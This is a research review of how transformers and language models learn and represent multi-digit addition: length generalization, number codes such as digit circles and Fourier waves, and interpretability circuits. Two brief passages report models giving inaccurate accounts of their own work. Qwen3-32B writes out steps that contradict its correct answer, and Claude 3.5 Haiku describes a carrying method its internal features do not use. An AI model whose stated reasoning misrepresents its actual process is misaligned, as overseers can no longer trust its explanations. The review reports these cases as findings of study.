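Six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones on numbers longer than those in training. Cho and colleagues suspect that larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

### Written working and repeated layers

Zhou and colleagues explain that written working, or a scratchpad, can help because RASP-L has no loops. With a scratchpad, each new token needs only one step of a loop. This helps only when each written step is easy to compute, and a scratchpad made performance worse on one of their other tasks.

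A scratchpad can hold the carries, but the network must still find the next pair of digits. Philip Lee's *Position as Probability* (2025) describes an earlier network that learned seven-digit addition perfectly with a scratchpad but scored 0% on eight digits. Lee's own network learns how far to move its point of attention at each step. After training on 10-digit sums with a scratchpad, it extended to more than 30 digits without index hints.

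*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combines a scratchpad with shared position codes to add several numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, with their digits reversed. One set of codes marks each digit's place, and another marks which number the network is adding.

Looped transformers get around the fixed number of layers by running the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) uses more passes for longer problems, so a step-by-step method no longer runs out of layers. But according to Philip Lee, the looped network adds binary numbers perfectly with exactly the right number of passes and gets nothing right with more or fewer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) has the network learn when to stop. It trains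 the network on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests it on numbers of 20 to 60 digits.

### Learning from its own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) kept a standard transformer and changed the training. They first trained a small network without position codes on correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. They then trained it on its own answers to 50,000 sums with 17 digits. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. Accuracy was almost perfect up to 100 digits.

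The usual digit order was harder. When the network started from 10-digit sums, its accuracy collapsed after a few rounds because its mistakes became training data for the next round. Many wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer clearly shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

These networks progressed from 16 digits to 100 gradually. In each round, they had to add numbers one digit longer than before, and then they trained at that new length. The researchers supplied the longer problems and the schedule, but not the correct answers. The results show that a standard transformer can represent addition at these lengths, but that training on short sums alone doesn't usually produce this ability.

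Training on other long tasks can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that networks trained only on reversed addition did poorly on numbers longer than those in training, but networks also trained on longer examples of related tasks could often add numbers as long as those examples.

### The longest results

By November 2026, transformers trained on short sums could typically add numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, according to Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026, *Differentiable Exact Learning*). *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that larger factors are hard to reach reliably, even with careful tuning. Models using the position codes from 2024 are still at the top of that range.

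Papazov and colleagues went much further with another kind of network. They trained small recurrent controllers that work on a grid of cells, as a person does long addition on squared paper. At each step, a controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. The training recordings of the schoolbook method showed every symbol and move, but not the expert's internal state, such as whether it was holding a carry.

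Training on 250 recordings of decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, was enough for several controllers to add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without a wrong step. Adding two such numbers made entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps. The controller has no position codes and reads only one cell at a time, so a longer sum takes more steps but involves no new kinds of input.

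*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar result for multiplication. Mamba, a type of recurrent network, was trained on written steps and tool use for problems whose first number had up to 20 digits. It remained accurate when that number had up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested.

The main results for addition are:

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
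| Index hints, units first (Zhou and colleagues) | over 40 | 50, longest carry chains | perfect in most runs |
| Index hints (Cho and colleagues) | up to 30 | 70 | complete failure |
| Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues) | up to 20 | up to 100 | 92.9% |
| Abacus embeddings, repeated layers (McLeish and colleagues) | up to 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | up to 30 | 200 | over 95% |
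| Own answers, units first (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues) | up to 16, then one more per round | 100 | near-perfect |
| Own answers, usual order (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues) | up to 10, then one more per round | 70 | over 98% |
| Recurrent controller with a grid (Papazov and colleagues) | up to 3 | 5,000 | no errors in the best runs |

### Collapse in fine-tuned language models

Most of these networks learned nothing but arithmetic. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, instead trained existing language models further on addition, usually with 50,000 sums, as part of a philosophical argument about following rules. They tested ordinary training and three kinds of help:

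- **Column decoder:** the model receives each number's digits already sorted into columns, and a separate part writes the answer from the units up.
- **Number features:** the model receives extra signals about each number's value, and extra training encourages it to represent things such as digit positions and carries.
- **Abacus-style codes:** the model receives a code for each digit's column.

The table gives the percentage of correct sums:

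| Model | Longest numbers in training | Help | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | number features | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
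| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | number features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus-style codes | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | number features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Without help, some models were nearly perfect at the training lengths and others were poor, but accuracy fell sharply for all of them on slightly longer numbers. A small, constant chance of error on each digit can't explain the drop. If that were the cause, a model that got 94% of sums right at up to 15 digits would get about 90% right at 17, but Llama-3.2-1B got 0.1% right at 16 and 17 digits.

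With every kind of help, accuracy still collapsed, but on longer numbers. The Abacus result is surprisingly weak. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell to 34% at 23 and 24 digits, whereas McLeish and colleagues' networks, trained on the same maximum length, were far more accurate at up to 100 digits. But McLeish and colleagues used 20 million training sums and built their networks for addition alone, so the collapse in Qwen3-0.6B may be due more to its training than to the limits of Abacus codes.

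Barman and colleagues also looked for remainders inside Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it sums of numbers from 0 to 999 and trained probes on its activations just before the answer. When the model had ordinary training, the probes could read the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and that of the second 98.1% of the time, but that of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. With number features, the figure for the sum rose to 84.8%, but accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed.

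The ordinary model gets most sums at its training lengths right, so it must determine the last digit somehow. Linear probes may miss this because it happens after the point where the probes were applied, or in a form they can't read. The result with number features is easier to interpret, because it shows that having the last digit of the sum available is not enough for adding longer numbers.

Giving a model the rule in words did not solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues described column addition in the prompt as a procedure that repeats for each digit, and asked models to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 90% correct at 5 digits to 39% at 35. Without the rule it scored 26% at 35 digits, so the rule helped, but the model often didn't follow it. At 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct answers came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it gave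 the right answer, 96460, after writing steps that led to 100000.

They also used a different task, checking whether all the numbers in a list are positive, to test putting a rule in the prompt and training on written steps. Both methods let models handle longer lists, but accuracy still collapsed eventually.

### Does failure mean that the rule is missing?

Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test two abilities at once: representing longer numbers and applying the rule to them. The column decoder gives the model aligned digits, but GPT-2 small still scored only 1.4% on numbers three or four digits longer than those it was trained on. Each column has its own position code, and they don't mention shifting these codes during training, as McLeish and colleagues did. The low score may therefore reflect untrained codes for the higher columns.

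The work on position codes is good evidence that alignment is often the obstacle. Abacus embeddings and position coupling contain no information about carrying, and networks that use them learn to carry from short sums alone. But a failing network may not have learned the same rule, because the successful networks used the new codes throughout training and may have learned a different method. A more direct test would be to correct only the alignment in a network that fails on long sums and see whether it then succeeds without more training.

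Success on longer numbers also needs careful interpretation, because the designer has often supplied part of the solution. Cho and colleagues say that they build the known structure of addition into the network. Position coupling identifies which digits belong in the same column, something a person has to learn as part of place value. Reversing the answer puts its digits in a convenient order. The input format that Dawes and colleagues used helps in much the same way.

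Papazov and colleagues' controllers received even more guidance, since their training recordings showed each move of the schoolbook method. Even so, the recordings did not determine what would happen on longer numbers. The researchers constructed a false rule for binary addition that matches every recording for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, only three more than the correct rule. In a set of six training configurations with networks large enough to represent the false rule, five still reached the 5,000-digit limit. Training seems to favour the correct rule, but nobody has yet explained why.

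They also prove that no general method can take any two such controllers and compute a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. However, a particular controller can be proved correct by examining its rules. Papazov and colleagues grouped the trained networks' internal states into a small number of discrete states and proved that the resulting controllers add numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the trained networks themselves only if we assume that longer runs would not reveal new states or transitions.

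## How do language models represent numbers internally?

In Llama 3, every whole number from 0 to 999 has its own token, so the model receives "352" as a single symbol. The symbol doesn't show that the number contains a 3, a 5 and a 2, or that it is one more than 351. The model has to learn these facts in training and hold them in the token's embedding or in later activations.

### Three possible codes

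Researchers have proposed three main forms for this information:

- **Separate digits.** The activations hold the 3, the 5 and the 2 separately. Probes should be able to read each digit, and a mistake should usually change one digit, so 852 is as likely an error as 353.
- **A magnitude on a line.** One direction in the activations tracks the number's size. A linear probe should recover the approximate value, and mistakes should be close, such as 351 or 354. The model should find it harder to compare 352 with 353 than with 852.
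- **Circles of fixed period.** The number has a place on several circles, each of which returns to its starting point after a fixed count of numbers, its period. On a circle of period 10, 352 shares its place with 2, 12 and 22, so the circle holds the residue (remainder) mod 10. Probes should read residues, and if only this circle is reliable, mistakes should be off by multiples of 10.

These predictions overlap. A circle of period 10 encodes the units digit, so a probe that reads this digit supports both the first and third codes. An answer that is off by exactly 10 also fits both.

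Engineers have built codes of the last two kinds. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes xVal, which multiplies one special token by the number's value, and FoNE, which uses sine and cosine waves with base-10 periods.

### Evidence for a line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values, but at every layer, fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. For 5,678, a 1% error is about 57, far too large for exact addition.

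The models seem to use this magnitude. When Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral-7B's activations in six middle layers towards larger numbers, its answer rose in 73% of cases. But another of their experiments supports the idea that the model represents digits separately. Mistral-7B reads one digit per token. On 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 7 with the one from the same position in 9999 + 1234. The activation at the 7 also encodes 567, the number read so far, but the model answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, as if only the tens digit had changed.

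The spacing along the line appears to be logarithmic. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between number activations in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The distances tracked the ratio between two numbers better than the difference, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. People show a similar pattern, comparing 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9 (*The Representational Geometry of Number*, 2026).

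Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to magnitude. However, the experiment was poorly suited to finding digit structure, because it measured only how many digits a number has, regardless of which digits they are. Also, every test number above 10 except 15 was a multiple of 10, so a code for the units digit would hardly have shown up.

How well a probe reads magnitude also depends on the text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes explained over 99.8% of the variation in log size in artificial prompts but only 51% in research papers.

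### Evidence for separate digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it compared positions on a number line, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been easiest, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

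On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of the model's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit.

Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit. Each probe places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36° apart, and predicts where the digit should fall. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Probes for base-5 digits were right 67% and 72% of the time, and no other base exceeded 16%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value almost never gave the right number. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama's tokens don't separate the digits.

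To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should add 5 to that digit without carrying. On "375 + 0 =", for example, rotating the tens digit's circle should give 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit to the magnitude direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the output, but given the low success rate, the model may also represent numbers in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

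Researchers have suggested that representing each digit separately protects against noise. If a model stored 120 as a single point on a number line, a 1% error would turn it into about 121. The same error is too small to change a digit when each digit is stored as a point on its own circle.

### Waves of several periods

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a code that combines a number's magnitude with its position on circles. (This is not the Zhou group that developed RASP-L.) They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it was 99.74% accurate. They then arranged the number embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were unusually strong. A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five numbers, so its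 value at a number depends only on the remainder when that number is divided by 5.

The same periods appeared in the scores that the model's layers gave to possible answers. For 15 + 93, waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers near 108 but barely distinguish 108 from 107. The wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and those of periods 5 and 10 narrow the choice further. Over a limited range, a very long wave works much like a straight line.

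To check that the model needs these waves, the researchers filtered them out of its attention layers, its MLP layers or both. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the waves' roles. Without long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

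The short waves came from training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on sums alone did not have them. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model. Those embeddings contain more than the waves, so the waves may not explain all of the improvement.

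### Similar codes in different models

Probes based on these waves can read numbers much more precisely than linear probes can. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each number has only one embedding, so they trained a probe on some numbers and tested it on others. The wave-based probe identified nearly every unseen number exactly in most models, but none when they shuffled the embeddings. The imprecision in Zhu and colleagues' readings may therefore come more from linear probes than from the models.

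OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require a clear wave pattern in the embeddings.

A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model compared. Ordinary word tokens showed no such agreement. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others. For numbers that span several tokens, a probe at the last token identified the token before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

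### A spike doesn't guarantee a readable residue

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the GPT-2-XL team, questioned what spikes prove. It found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined that was trained on natural text, including transformers, recurrent language models, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The spikes appeared even without a model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others.

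They then trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could read the residue from each number's embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the residue mod 10, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older type, was at chance, although its waves of period 10 were stronger than the transformer's. The plain counts were also at chance.

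Fu and colleagues prove that a spike at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to identify a number's residue modulo T. The strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers depends only on how far apart the average embeddings for the different residues are. If the strength is zero, the averages coincide and the probe can only guess. But even when the averages differ, the embeddings within each residue group may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

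Their example places each number on a line:

```
position of n = A × (n mod 10) + B × (number of whole tens in n)
```

If a model places each number from 0 to 999 on a line, its position could be A times the last digit plus B times the number formed by the remaining digits (99 for 997). When A is 5 and B is 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate all ten endings. When B is 31, 7 is at 35, 17 is at 66 and 997 is at 3,104, and numbers with all nine other endings lie between 7 and 17. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each ending, so its accuracy falls to about 11%. But the average position of numbers ending in 8 is still 5 beyond that of numbers ending in 7, and the same holds for every other pair of consecutive last digits, so the waves of period 10 are as strong as before.

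Large variation within each residue group also hid the differences between groups in many dimensions of the LSTM's embeddings. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, reduced this problem and raised κ for the residue mod 10 from chance to 39.

This result weakens any argument that relies on spikes alone. The GPT-2-XL study also had filtering experiments, which showed that the waves affected the answers.

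### Two ways to learn readable residues

The first way is through ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited how much of it the model could see at once. The spikes hardly changed, but the probe's score did:

| Change | κ for the residue mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
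| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | chance |

The model thus learns residues both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Number frequencies alone produce spikes but not readable residues. The model trained on the original text also learned addition faster in further training than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This doesn't show that the residues caused the faster learning, because random replacement also destroys everything else the text could teach about numbers.

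The second way is through addition of numbers that span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. Each answer token is the sum of two input tokens and any carry, mod 1000, so the network has to do modular addition at every position. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000, the residues modulo those numbers became almost perfectly readable.

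When every number and every sum fit in a single token, nothing in the setup made 1000 special. The waves the networks learned varied with the random initialization and the training method, and the probes stayed near chance. One of these networks still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, so adding single-token numbers doesn't require decimal residues.

The number base also determines which residues appear. Probes could read residues mod 3, 5 and 15 from models trained on six-digit sums in base 15. Training in base 16 produced neither the expected spikes nor readable residues. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 split into smaller factors that share no divisor greater than 1, and 16 does not.

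### From residues to place value

Place value describes 17 as one ten and seven units. A residue code describes it by its remainders:

| Period | Residue of 17 | Numbers below 100 with the same residue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, …, 97 |
| 10 | 7 | 7, 17, 27, …, 97 |
| 20 | 17 | 17, 37, 57, 77, 97 |
| 50 | 17 | 17, 67 |
| 100 | 17 | 17 |

The units digit is n mod 10. However precisely a network holds that residue, it can't distinguish 17 from 87. The tens digit also needs n mod 100:

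```
tens digit = (n mod 100 − n mod 10) / 10 = (17 − 7) / 10 = 1
```

Neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a network that reads the tens digit from this circle alone must distinguish neighbours such as 19 and 20. Reading 17 three places too high gives 20, which changes the tens digit from 1 to 2. If the network has already computed that the units digit is 7, the only candidates are 7, 17, 27 and so on, which are 36° apart. An error of almost 18° on the circle then still gives 17.

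This complicates the evidence for separate digits, because Levy and Geva's probes could succeed even if the model has no separate tens digit. On their circle for the tens digit, the numbers 10 to 19 should all share one point. On a circle of period 100 they spread over about 32°, but a probe that picks the nearest tens digit could still classify them all correctly if there were very little noise. Reading the correct tens digit of a sum from the network doesn't prove that it represents a carry either, since (17 + 15) mod 100 is 32 whether or not the network represents the carry from 7 + 5.

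Models seem to encode the necessary residues of the numbers they read. Fu and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on numbers up to 999,999, using a probe at the last token. The probe scored at least 96 for the residue mod 100 and at least 88 for the residue mod 1000.

The evidence is weaker for sums. The probes that Barman and colleagues used on Llama-3.2-1B could usually read the last digit of a sum after training with number features, but they got the sum mod 100 right only 9.6% of the time. A probe that read the last digit equally reliably and guessed the tens digit would be right about 8.5% of the time. The model may still represent the tens digit in a form that these probes, which test for a circular representation, can't detect.

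Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B seems to leave out the hundreds digit when it adds months. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the activations for this sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, but sometimes 114. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place for months because the sums are always small. The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same remainder when divided by any of these.

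## Do language models add by an algorithm or by a collection of heuristics?

A language model may represent 36 and 59 by their rough sizes and remainders, but it still has to combine them to get 95. Researchers have variously described this step as a large set of simple rules, a rotation, two calculations that run in parallel, or a calculation by 28 neurons that also add months and hours. They studied models that answer immediately, without writing out steps.

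### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They first used activation patching to look for the circuit that does the arithmetic. On 226 − 68, for example, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on an unrelated sum, 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38.

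In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Each copied information about one number or the operator to the last position, the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer at that position, and probes could read it from layer 16 onwards.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured the logit of the correct answer. They converted this into a faithfulness score, where 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a model with every part averaged. The circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations. The test used only problems that the full model had already solved, so this score does not mean that the circuit got 96% of all problems right.

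About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Plots of when each neuron became active showed that some responded to a range of values, some to a residue, and some to a pattern of digits. A program compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems that a rule should cover, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. It classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation as heuristic neurons.

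The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 is one that responds to 226 − 68. The other rules in this table are illustrations of the same general kind:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Both numbers are even, so the answer is even | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The numbers end in 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 8 | yes | no | yes | yes |
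| The answer has the form 15_ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rules in favour | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

No rule represents the borrow that the schoolbook method would need, yet 158 has the most support.

If the rules combine like this, removing one type should mainly affect the problems it covers. When the researchers set all neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on those problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The researchers also chose neurons to remove separately for each problem, from those whose rules applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

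These results show that the neurons matter for the problems their patterns suggest. They are weaker evidence against an algorithm, because removing the active parts of an exact method would also break it.

Nikankin and colleagues also cite the model's mistakes as evidence for heuristics, since a true algorithm should not make any. They compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable heuristic neurons, but together those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less. Some neurons also stayed inactive on problems that fitted their rule. An exact algorithm built from imprecise parts could fail in the same way.

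In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics formed gradually during training and did not replace an earlier method. They were developing from the earliest stage at which the model was good at arithmetic, about a sixth of the way through. At each stage, the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. In small networks that grok, by contrast, a general method replaces a memorised table.

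### Adding on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

A point that moves round a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number by one line and four circles, which they call a generalised helix:

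```
a  →  a,  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

To test whether GPT-J uses these nine quantities, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the value that the helix formula gives for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer, at the best layer for each method:

| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
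|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| The main directions of variation in the activations | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix therefore keeps most of what GPT-J needs for addition. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The helix explained less on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it gave a rise of 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation and 6.65 for the main directions of variation.

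Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock method, which adds the angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

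All four circles would give the same readings for 195, so the model needs the line to tell the two apart.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring information about both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the answer's logit. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum restored the right answer better than the 27 main directions of variation did.

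The same pattern appeared in single neurons. GPT-J could still answer 80% of the test sums when the researchers kept about 1% of its neurons and replaced the rest with averages. They approximated each neuron's input as a mixture of straight lines and waves with the same four periods. The model performed about 75% as well with these approximations as with the real values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified helices for the two inputs and for the sum, but they could not find the rotation itself, meaning the multiplications that would turn the input helices into the helix for the sum. "Clock" is therefore a guess about the middle step, since the pizza method in small networks also starts with circles for the inputs and ends with the right angle for the answer. They acknowledge that the clock could be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer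 in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that is made of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped which features activated which others, and ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see which sums activated each feature.

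"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding "about 36 to about 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, with a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

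This method gets the tens digit right without carrying if the size estimate is less than 5 away from the answer. An estimate of 89, for instance, would be closer to 85 than to 95.

The pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. An intermediate step of this kind is necessary because a feature can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the separate numbers. A feature adds an amount for each input and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose that one is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four amounts, so together they are also above zero, and at least one of them must be above zero by itself. The feature would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

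To test the map, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the prediction was only partly right. Suppressing the size features left the last-digit path intact.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the same features were active as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of that method.

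The feature for endings 6 and 9 was also active in text with no sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for endings 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So this part of the method isn't limited to answering one form of question.

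The largest set of substitute features for Haiku reproduced the model's activations with an error of about 22%, so the two paths may leave out part of the calculation.

### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, as well as ordinary sums. To find where the model combines the two inputs, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the activations that hold a chosen quantity. The method tests these directions by swapping their values between two prompts and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

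In all four tasks, the model combined the inputs at the last token, in the layer 18 MLP. The researchers then copied the relevant activations between tasks. Activations from "6+8=" should turn the answer to any question about months into February, because 14 is two more than 12. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, the same kind of copying worked at least 40% of the time.

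The reverse patch, from a month question into an addition prompt, gave 14 and sometimes 114 for "six months after August". Across all the month questions, it produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as sums of 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

This patch also showed that when the model got a month question wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Among the questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the right sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time.

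Just 28 of this layer's MLP neurons, about 0.2%, do most of its adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Sixteen of the 28 are important for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours.

The neurons form clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes towards a fixed point on the circle for its period, and the combined push of a cluster gives the residue of the sum. For 18 + 4, the period-5 cluster combines the residues 3 and 4 and should point to 2, the residue of 22.

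*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of its study, compares this to a residue number system, which stores each number as a set of remainders. Such a system adds the remainders separately, with no carrying between them.

The small periods seem to make the answer more precise. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

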